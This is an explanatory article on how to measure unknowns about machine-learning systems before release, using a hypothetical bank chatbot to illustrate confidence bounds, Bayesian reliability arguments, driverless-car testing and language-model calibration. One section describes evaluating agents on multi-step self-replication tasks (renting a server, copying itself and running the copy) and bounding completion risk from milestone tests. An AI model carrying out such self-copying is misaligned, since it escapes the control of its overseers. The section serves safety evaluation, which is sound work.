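# Measuring what is unknown about a machine-learning system before deployment

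## What can be unknown about a system before it is released

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell from the code alone what it will do with a given input, so developers learn about it largely by testing it on inputs, judging the outputs and counting the failures. Pre-deployment evaluation is this testing done before release. For some failures it gives a good estimate of how often they occur, but it gives no estimate for a failure that nobody thought to look for. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that developers cannot deploy many such systems without the risk that a previously unknown scenario will make them fail.

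Older kinds of software have set a high standard for reliability. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), established techniques for critical software support failure rates below one in a billion, whereas an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test.

A hypothetical bank has built a customer assistant, a chat program based on a large language model, that answers questions about accounts and can do a few simple jobs such as blocking a lost card. Staff tested it on customers' questions from 3,000 logged conversations in the bank's old human-staffed chat. It made a minor mistake, such as quoting an out-of-date fee, in 60 conversations. It did nothing on the bank's list of serious failures, which includes showing one customer another's account details. The bank now wants to open the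 assistant to everyone, which would mean about 10 million conversations a month.

Sixty minor failures in 3,000 tests is a rate of 2 percent. If that rate holds, customers will encounter 200,000 minor failures a month, which is unpleasant, but the bank can plan for it. The absence of account disclosures in the tests is harder to interpret. If the assistant disclosed account details in one conversation out of 100,000, there would be about 100 disclosures a month, but 3,000 tests would still find none 97 times in 100.

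### The parts of a performance claim

A checkable claim about how well a system works has four parts, each of which can be unknown before release: the system, a defined failure, an operating distribution (the mix of inputs and circumstances that the system will meet in use, with their frequencies) and a failure rate (the share of uses in which the defined failure occurs). "We tested it and it works" is too vague to check. For the bank, a checkable claim would be that this version of the assistant, with these instructions and this access to records, quotes a wrong fee in a stated share of the conversations that customers will have with it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main case, similarly argues that a score matters less than the claim it supports, "under which conditions, and with what assumptions".

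Even though the bank built the system, it may have tested only part of it. The assistant is a model plus written instructions, a database and a human colleague who takes over when a customer complains. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a parallel from legal work. One study may estimate a model's mean benchmark score, another the probability of a defect after a lawyer has reviewed the output, and a third the rate at which defects reach clients. None of these numbers can substitute for another. A bank that quotes the model vendor's benchmark score in its release papers is using an estimate about the model in place of one about the whole assistant.

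Someone then has to decide what counts as a failure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define failure precisely in advance, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to look for whatever a machine can score. A grading program can easily compare a quoted fee with the price list. It will have more trouble deciding whether the assistant brushed off a customer describing money trouble, so failures of that sort may well be missing from the 60.

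Whether the 3,000 conversations represent the operating distribution depends on where they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without saying which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For the bank, even generalized accuracy may not match performance after release, because it covers only questions like those in the old chat logs, and customers may write differently to a machine or ask it things they would never have asked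 a clerk.

Even with the other three parts settled, the rate is still uncertain, because another 3,000 conversations from the same source might produce 52 minor failures, or 68. Confidence bounds express how much a count like this is likely to vary.

### Chance, ignorance and what Knight called risk

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty by its origin. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines aleatoric as "relating to chance" and epistemic as "relating to knowledge". A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. That variation is aleatoric. Nobody at the bank has checked how often the assistant goes wrong on joint accounts, so the uncertainty about that rate is epistemic. The textbook rule is that more data removes epistemic uncertainty but does not reduce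 aleatoric uncertainty.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to prove that more of the same data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose a hidden coin has already landed, and observations can be collected at two places. Each observation at the first place is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin, while each observation at the second shows the hidden coin's face. Someone who wants to predict an observation at the second place learns nothing from a million observations at the first, even though the uncertainty comes entirely from lack of knowledge and one observation at the second would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from somewhere else can remove. If a small share of the usual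 data does come from the second place, learning becomes possible, but the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that share.

The bank is in this position because its old chat served only logged-in customers, whereas the new assistant will also answer strangers on the public website. Testing it on 30,000 more conversations from the logs would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show how the assistant handles strangers. The bank could learn a good deal about that by having a few colleagues pose as strangers for an afternoon.

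Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues found epistemic uncertainty defined in terms of densities, information and variance, which are different quantities. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) illustrates the conflict with a case in which the data have narrowed the candidates to two models that contradict each other, each completely certain. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. The same paper argues that the distinction fails for systems that interact with users. An assistant that can ask "which of your accounts?", for example, can resolve uncertainty that had looked like noise. The distinction is still useful as a rough guide, but for a release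 decision it is more useful to ask what kind of data would remove the uncertainty and whether the bank can get it.

An older distinction, from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), comes closer to that. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot, now often called Knightian uncertainty. Measuring it requires a group of similar cases and a record of how they turned out. Knight's standard example of risk is champagne bottles bursting. A producer loses nearly the same share of bottles every year, so he treats the loss as a cost, like labour. The assistant's minor failures are similar, because the bank can budget for the staff who will correct them. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory faces the second kind of uncertainty. He has an opinion, and some sense of how reliable it is, but there are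 too few cases like his to tabulate. A bank launching its first assistant is more like the manufacturer than the champagne producer.

Knight saw every gradation between a well-sorted group of insured houses and a wholly unique judgement. One can always form a class "if the bars are let down", so it is necessary to check how alike its members are. He repeated a statistician's warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, whose death rate was lower than that of the general population at home. The general population includes the old and the very young, so the lower rate was not due to the climate. Treating chat logs as representative of all customers would be the same mistake if elderly customers preferred to telephone.

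Engineers use "risk" to mean a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, so "measurable uncertainty" is the safer name for Knight's first kind. This is uncertainty about a defined event for which relevant samples or a tested model exist, so that it can be given a number with known error. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes Knight calling it "not in effect an uncertainty at all". That is true for a producer with a cellar full of bottles, but less true where a single event can be ruinous. Knight also observed that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only one instance is at issue.

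### Unknown to whom

The best-known vocabulary for what is unknown comes from a press conference on February 12, 2002, at which the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and "the ones we don't know we don't know" (Skepticblog, *The Unknown Unknowns*, 2012). The philosopher Ann Kerwin had already used the terms in *None too solid* (1993), an essay on medical ignorance. Her list has six entries: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, errors, things we know without knowing that we do, taboos, and truths too painful to admit. The familiar two-by-two table is a later, shorter version, which the psychologist Michael Smithson presents as an adaptation of her account in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*.

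In the bank's case, the minor failure rate is close to a known known, and the rate of account disclosures is a known unknown. An unknown known would be something the complaints staff have known for years but never told the test team, such as that customers still call a savings account by its name from before a merger. The unknown unknowns are unanticipated failure modes, which are distinct ways of going wrong that no one had listed and so no one tested for.

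Smithson adds that people who use the table must keep track of who is ignorant and who is making the claim, which they tend not to do. The bank's auditor can point to something that the test team does not know it does not know. The team cannot do this for itself, because naming the item would mean it was already aware of it. It can still infer that such items exist, for example because every earlier release produced a surprise. Smithson also distinguishes false beliefs from things nobody has thought about. If the team wrongly believes that the assistant cannot reach closed accounts, a check will expose the error. If nobody has thought about the matter, there is no belief to check, and the most practical remedy available is to work with people who know different things.

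*Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) distinguishes what engineers do not know from what the vehicle, or a single model inside it, fails to identify. A camera model may detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same person in the next, or it may miss people in a style of clothing that was absent from its training data. The vehicle may also ignore a pedestrian detected by its laser sensor because its software ranks the camera higher. Engineers may or may not know about any of these gaps. A model can also give correct outputs in situations that its engineers never considered.

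The two kinds of ignorance call for different measures at the bank. Suppose the bank launched a new mortgage last week, and the model answers questions about it fluently but wrongly, without signaling low confidence. The builders know about this gap, so they can route mortgage questions to staff. When they don't know about a gap, a low-confidence signal from the model might be their first hint. They should not rely on getting one, because the National Academies report that existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data covered a new input at all.

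### Three questions that sort the unknowns

Whether an unknown about a system can be measured depends on three questions: is the failure defined, is there a way to sample it, and do the samples resemble real use? Measurement stops where the answer to any of them is no. Here are the answers for four unknowns about the bank assistant.

| What the bank does not know | Defined? | Can be sampled? | Samples resemble real use? |
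|---|---|---|---|
| How often logged-in customers will get a wrong fee | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| How often fraudsters will extract account details | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many customers will fall behind on a loan within a year of following its advice | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| How often it will fail in a way that nobody has listed | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The wrong fees can be measured, with a reservation about how people write to machines. For logged-in customers, disclosures of account details can also be measured, because finding none in a series of tests still gives a count of zero.

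The bank can hire testers to play fraudsters and measure how often they succeed. But real fraudsters repeat what works and share it with others, and nobody knows how many there will be, so the testers' success rate doesn't show how often real fraud will succeed. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use.

The loan question is clearly defined, but there is no data to answer it yet because the year has not passed. The bank could estimate the answer with a tested model that links kinds of advice to later arrears, but it has no such model.

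Little can be said in advance about the last row, and it has no example because any failure we could name would belong in a different row. A failure leaves the last row once someone identifies it. Suppose a tester notices the assistant telling a customer "your card is now blocked" when it has only filed a request, a failure nobody had listed. The team names it false confirmation, defines it as a statement that a job is done when the bank's records show otherwise, and writes a test that compares the two. The team can then measure how often it happens. How quickly they can do this depends on earlier choices. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* stresses that logging and failure definitions determine what anyone can conclude later. If the bank kept the transcripts and a record of every action, the team can check the original 3,000 conversations for false confirmations, but if it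 stored only "pass" or "fail", they have to start again.

Madala and Do write that, for vehicles, unknown unknowns mostly become known unknowns once they are exposed. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, builds on this idea. It groups driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, manufacturers should shrink both hazardous groups and enlarge the known harmless one. NIST has a similar aim in testing language models with human participants, which can reveal effects "not known ahead of time", according to one of its officials in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

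Something that has been measured can also become unknown again. If the bank replaces the underlying model in March, or opens the assistant to business customers, the 2 percent describes the earlier system or clientele, and the rate of wrong fees is unmeasured again until someone repeats the test.

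## What a limited number of tests can show about a failure rate

The bank's 3,000 test conversations contained no serious failure. A result like this limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

Suppose the assistant fails seriously in a share p of conversations, and the outcome of one conversation has no bearing on any other. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, 3,000 passes in a row would be a miracle. At 1 in 1,000 they would happen about 5 times in 100, which is unlucky for the bank but quite possible. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

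(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n once n is more than a few dozen. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month still possible in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | just under 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 10,000 |
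| 29,956 | just under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The bank's clean record is compatible with up to about 10,000 serious failures a month, though the true number may well be zero. To bring that upper limit down to one a month, the bank would need 30 million conversations without a serious failure, which is three months of full traffic.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many banks tested their assistants this way, at most 5% of them would compute a bound below their assistant's true failure rate. It does not mean that this assistant's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the tests. A bank that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, and its 3,000 tests without a serious failure are then consistent with up to about 15,000 serious failures a month.

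### When some of the tests fail

The same reasoning applies when some tests fail. With k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. This is about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two. If the bank had found one account disclosure in its 3,000 conversations, the upper bound would be about 16,000 disclosures a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1% while allowing one failure, the bank would need to plan about 4,740 tests, instead of the 2,995 needed when it allows none, and it would have to choose between these plans before testing. If it plans 2,995 tests and extends the series after seeing a failure, it has two chances to pass, and its confidence is less than 95%.

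For the 60 minor failures, the bank wants both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. The textbook interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This gives 1.5% to 2.5%. The Wilson score interval of 1927, a slightly better formula, gives 1.6% to 2.6%. Together, the two intervals imply 150,000 to 260,000 minor failures a month, if customers behave like those in the logs.

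The textbook formula is unreliable when few tests fail. If none fail, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did well. The exact method, which extends the clean-record calculation above, gave wider intervals than necessary, but for a release decision an interval that is too wide is less harmful than one that is too narrow.

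Bowyer and colleagues consider the textbook formula adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. When failures are rare, it is safer to judge whether the formula is adequate by the number of failures than by the number of tests, because the formula gives the same zero-width interval after 3,000 tests without a failure as after 30. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock use the formula's normal approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures.

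Comparisons between models need error bars too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that on a benchmark of a few thousand items, a two-point gap between two models is frequently within the noise. Suppose the bank tries a second model on the same 3,000 conversations and counts 45 minor failures instead of 60. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference of 0.5 percentage points has an interval from −0.2 to 1.2, so chance could explain it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question instead, which requires no extra testing as long as the individual results are kept. If both models failed on 40 of the conversations, then only the first failed on another 20 and only the second on another 5. The interval shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8 points, and the second model is very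 probably better.

### When tests count for less than their number

All of these formulas assume independent tests, but test sets often contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of questions about the same passage, equal to the product of their deviations from the average score. When questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the 9,622 questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would.

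*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, needed the same correction. Its 600 requests are variants of 60 originals, and each model answered every request 10 times.

The correction does not help when no test fails, because every score then equals the average and the corrected standard error is zero. A cruder method still works, which is to apply 3/n to a single answer from each family. Suppose all 6,000 answers from one model on *EU-Agent-Bench* had been lawful. Using all of them would bound the rate of illegal behaviour at 0.05%, while using one per family leaves 60 tests and a bound of about 5%. The second bound holds however closely the members of a family resemble each other, provided the 60 originals are a random sample of requests. If the bank's 3,000 conversations came from 600 customers with five each, the same method would raise its upper bound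 from 10,000 serious failures a month to about 50,000.

Asking the same question many times creates the most extreme kind of family. This is still useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the fifth try. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) first scored models on about 90 safety prompts, with three responses each, at the least random setting. Broadwater then sampled the same prompts repeatedly, at settings with up to moderately high randomness, and found substantially different failure rates among models whose first scores had been comparable.

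But the extra responses give information only about those 90 prompts. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions the testers chose and a part that comes from the model's randomness on each question. Asking every question K times divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from hopeless to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If the bank asked "how do I block my card?" 3,000 times, it would have a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for that sentence and almost no information about anything else. Even that bound might be too low, because server conditions can make repeated responses resemble each other, as Broadwater notes.

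Graders also make mistakes. If the bank's grader, whether a person or a program, catches only a share s of the serious failures, a test run with no recorded failures bounds p × s, so the upper bound on p is 3/(s × n). A grader that catches four in five raises the upper bound from 10,000 to 12,500 failures a month, which the bank could accept. If the grader never recognises a disclosure when the assistant paraphrases a balance, the tests provide no bound for that kind of disclosure. False alarms inflate the count. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 innocent conversation in 1,000, it will flag about three of the 3,000 test conversations, probably all innocent.

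The bank can have people reread whatever the program flags, and can estimate how many failures it misses by planting known ones among the transcripts. But the rule of three also applies to the program. If it catches all 29 planted failures, its miss rate could still be nearly 10%, and planted failures resemble only those that somebody has thought of. The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, and about the "oracle" that judges whether an output is right, therefore now matter more than the number of tests.

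### The limit on very low rates

Engineers faced the hardest version of the clean-record problem in aviation, where regulators want some failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A satisfactory test would take even longer, because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

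One way to estimate a very low failure rate is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones become steadily harder to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

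The other way is to have three teams write the program separately and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and independently of the others, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini offer the plausible explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Testers could measure the joint failures directly, but these are so rare that doing so would again require the original testing times. A bank that has a second language model check the first should be equally wary of multiplying the two failure rates.

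These testing times depend on how fast a test runs. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, and testing it takes about as long as flying. Butler and Finelli also calculated that a system that receives one input a month, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need 16 days of testing. The bank's assistant is somewhere in between. The bank can run thousands of simulated conversations side by side, so it can run 30 million if it has the money. It is harder to ensure that the simulated customers resemble real ones and that the grader is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini later denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish varies with the system and the evidence available about it.

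When there are too few tests to show that a system's failure rate is low enough, designers can avoid depending on that rate. Under British guidelines for nuclear power in 1993, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### Driverless miles

Developers can't speed up driving on real roads, so driverless cars face a milder form of the aviation problem. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

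That is the best case, with no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

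By the end of June 2026 Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. This total can't be compared directly with the 275 million miles, which have to be free of deaths. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The evidence is strong for crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo had about 3, while human drivers covering the same distance in those areas would have had about 58.

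The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software and hardware, and the comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow. The record is therefore only partial evidence of how a new version would perform on a snowy motorway. Waymo drove these miles while running a public service, so the strongest evidence about the cars came after release, much as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

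### Adding what people believed beforehand

A confidence bound ignores everything the bank knew before testing. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used this to calculate how long a clean record is likely to continue. They began with a prior that gives every failure rate per hour, λ, equal weight. After t₀ clean hours, the updated distribution is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that distribution gives

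t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, a system must already have run for a billion hours without one. After 3,000 conversations without a serious failure, the bank's system has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without one, but only about 3 chances in 10,000 of completing all of the first month's 10 million.

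Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since it represents an observer who knows nothing about how the system was built. More favourable priors are hard to justify, however. In one of their examples, an observer sees the system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. That observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test barely changed the estimate. A supplier's good reputation doesn't help much either. If an observer starts from ignorance and sees n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

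Conservative Bayesian inference partly addresses this difficulty. Few people can defend a complete prior, but an engineer may be able to defend a single statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and its successor *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explain how the method searches all of them and reports the result from the least favourable one.

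Suppose a separate program at the bank checks every account number before the assistant can display it, so the engineers are 80% confident before testing that the rate of serious failures is below 1 in 100,000. They want to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but clean tests are most likely. After 3,000 clean tests, their confidence in the claim rises from 80% to 84%. It reaches 95% after about 17,300 clean tests, whereas the rule of three requires 30,000 for 95% confidence. The two 95% figures mean different things, but bank managers are likely to treat them alike. If the engineers had started at 90%, about 8,300 tests would be enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same comparison for driverless cars and finds that high prior confidence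 could reduce the test miles to a feasible number.

The engineers' belief reduces the number of tests needed, so somebody has to examine whether the account-number check deserves that much trust. The engineers also have to believe in a lower failure rate than the one being claimed. If they were 80% confident only that the rate was below the claimed 1 in 10,000, the least favourable prior would put all its weight at or just above that rate. Tests without failures could not distinguish a rate at 1 in 10,000 from one just above it, so the confidence would stay at 80% however many tests were run.

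*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another, so that the assessor need not assume independent tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another extension, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases a vehicle in stages. At each stage the method gives a cautious lower bound on the probability of operating for a limited period without failure, and safe operation in one stage supports making the next stage larger. The same paper cites earlier work identifying conditions under which road testing still cannot demonstrate the desired reliability.

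### Tasks that take several steps

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Some kinds of harm require an agent to succeed at several steps, such as renting a server, copying itself there and getting the copy to run, and whoever directs the agent can keep trying. Agents rarely complete every step in tests, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state just before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what evaluators can conclude about a long campaign of attempts if all those runs fail. The result depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

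One reanalysis used a published record in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If a model's success rate is the same at every milestone, its forty failures are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a rate of up to 8.8%. Its chance of passing all four in succession is then at most 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal rates compatible with the record do not raise this limit.

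If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Each attempt is one try at one milestone, so in a campaign of B attempts, such a run can start in at most B − 3 places. The risk of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign, and the bound from the same forty failures stays below 1% for only 10 attempts.

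The gap widens for longer campaigns. To certify a completion risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean responses if a failed attempt erases all the attacker's progress and about 16 million if the attacker keeps it. A fraudster targeting the bank's assistant would usually keep their progress, because they would still have a customer's date of birth after coaxing it out of an earlier conversation.

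These certificates depend on the untested assumption that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if the states it reaches on its own are easier to continue from than the prepared ones. It also fails if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that makes every step succeed, and in the rest every step fails. Tests from fresh starts would show a 5% success rate at each of two milestones, suggesting a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts, when the true chance is 5%. The model also excludes shortcuts that bypass a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite 2024 work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the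 whole task.

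## Measuring the system's uncertainty about a single answer

The bank can use a 2% failure rate to estimate how many minor failures to expect, but not to predict which conversations will contain them. The assistant is probably right about opening hours nearly every time and wrong much more often about, say, overdraft fees for joint accounts. If the bank could identify doubtful answers as they came in, it could send them to staff. CSET describes the aim as building systems that "know what they don't know", such as a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer, and calls this an open research problem.

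### Calibration

The easiest way to get such a score is from the model itself. Developers can ask a language model to state how confident it is, or they can use the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Both methods give a number between 0 and 1 for each answer. A system is calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right at every level of confidence. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are correct.

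Nobody can check this on one answer, which is simply right or wrong. Testers therefore sort many answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each group m by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy of group m − average confidence of group m|

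Suppose the bank checks 1,000 answers. In 900 of them the assistant's confidence averages 99%, and 891 are right, so confidence matches accuracy. In the other 100 its confidence averages 96%, but only 89 are right, a gap of 7 percentage points. The expected calibration error is 0.1 × 7, or 0.7 points. That score looks excellent even though errors are almost three times as common as the confidence implies in the group where the bank most needs a warning.

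Confidence scores need to differ between right and wrong answers, as well as have a low calibration error. An assistant that gave every answer a confidence of 98% and was wrong 2% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to distrust.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. The bank can replace each reported confidence with the accuracy it measured in that group, so that 96% becomes 89%. This is called recalibration, and it needs only a set of answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

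### How well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tend to be overconfident. The study tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and got 79% right. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic problems from the American law-school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

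The same researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, and reports the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from official life tables. At the one-year margin, the models reported 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, barely changed as the questions got harder, so its overconfidence grew by almost as much as the true chance fell. LifeEval is a favourable test because the wording of a question shows how hard it is, unlike the wording of a question about a bank fee.

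Other tests found larger errors. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) ran 24,000 trials on four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated, while Kimi K2 got 23.3% of its answers right with a calibration error of 0.726. If Kimi K2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. All five, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were overconfident.

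The most extreme figures come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In August 2025 the best model on its leaderboard scored 25%, and calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Newer models score far higher. Part of the gap comes from how the organisers chose the questions, since they accepted only those that several leading models had already answered incorrectly. Any model with ordinary confidence would look badly overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The bank should expect the opposite bias if it measures calibration on easy questions.

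Calibration also depends on the inputs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues showing that calibration worsens under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. Even a trivial shift can have a large effect. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested Laya, a model that returns decisions with confidence scores, on text converted to capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Recalibrating on the normal text reduced the error to 0.169, and recalibrating on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. A bank that recalibrates on its old chat logs can expect some of the benefit to carry over to strangers on the website, but it should recalibrate again once it has their messages.

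Training can help too. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training models to report their confidence both before and after they reason. Models trained this way on mathematics problems were better calibrated on science and trivia questions than models trained with the best method that uses a single confidence estimate, though clear errors remained.

### Disagreement among several models or samples

Developers can also measure uncertainty by checking whether several models agree, rather than using what one model reports about itself. They train a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same task from different random starting points. They then give each one the same question and measure how much the predictions differ.

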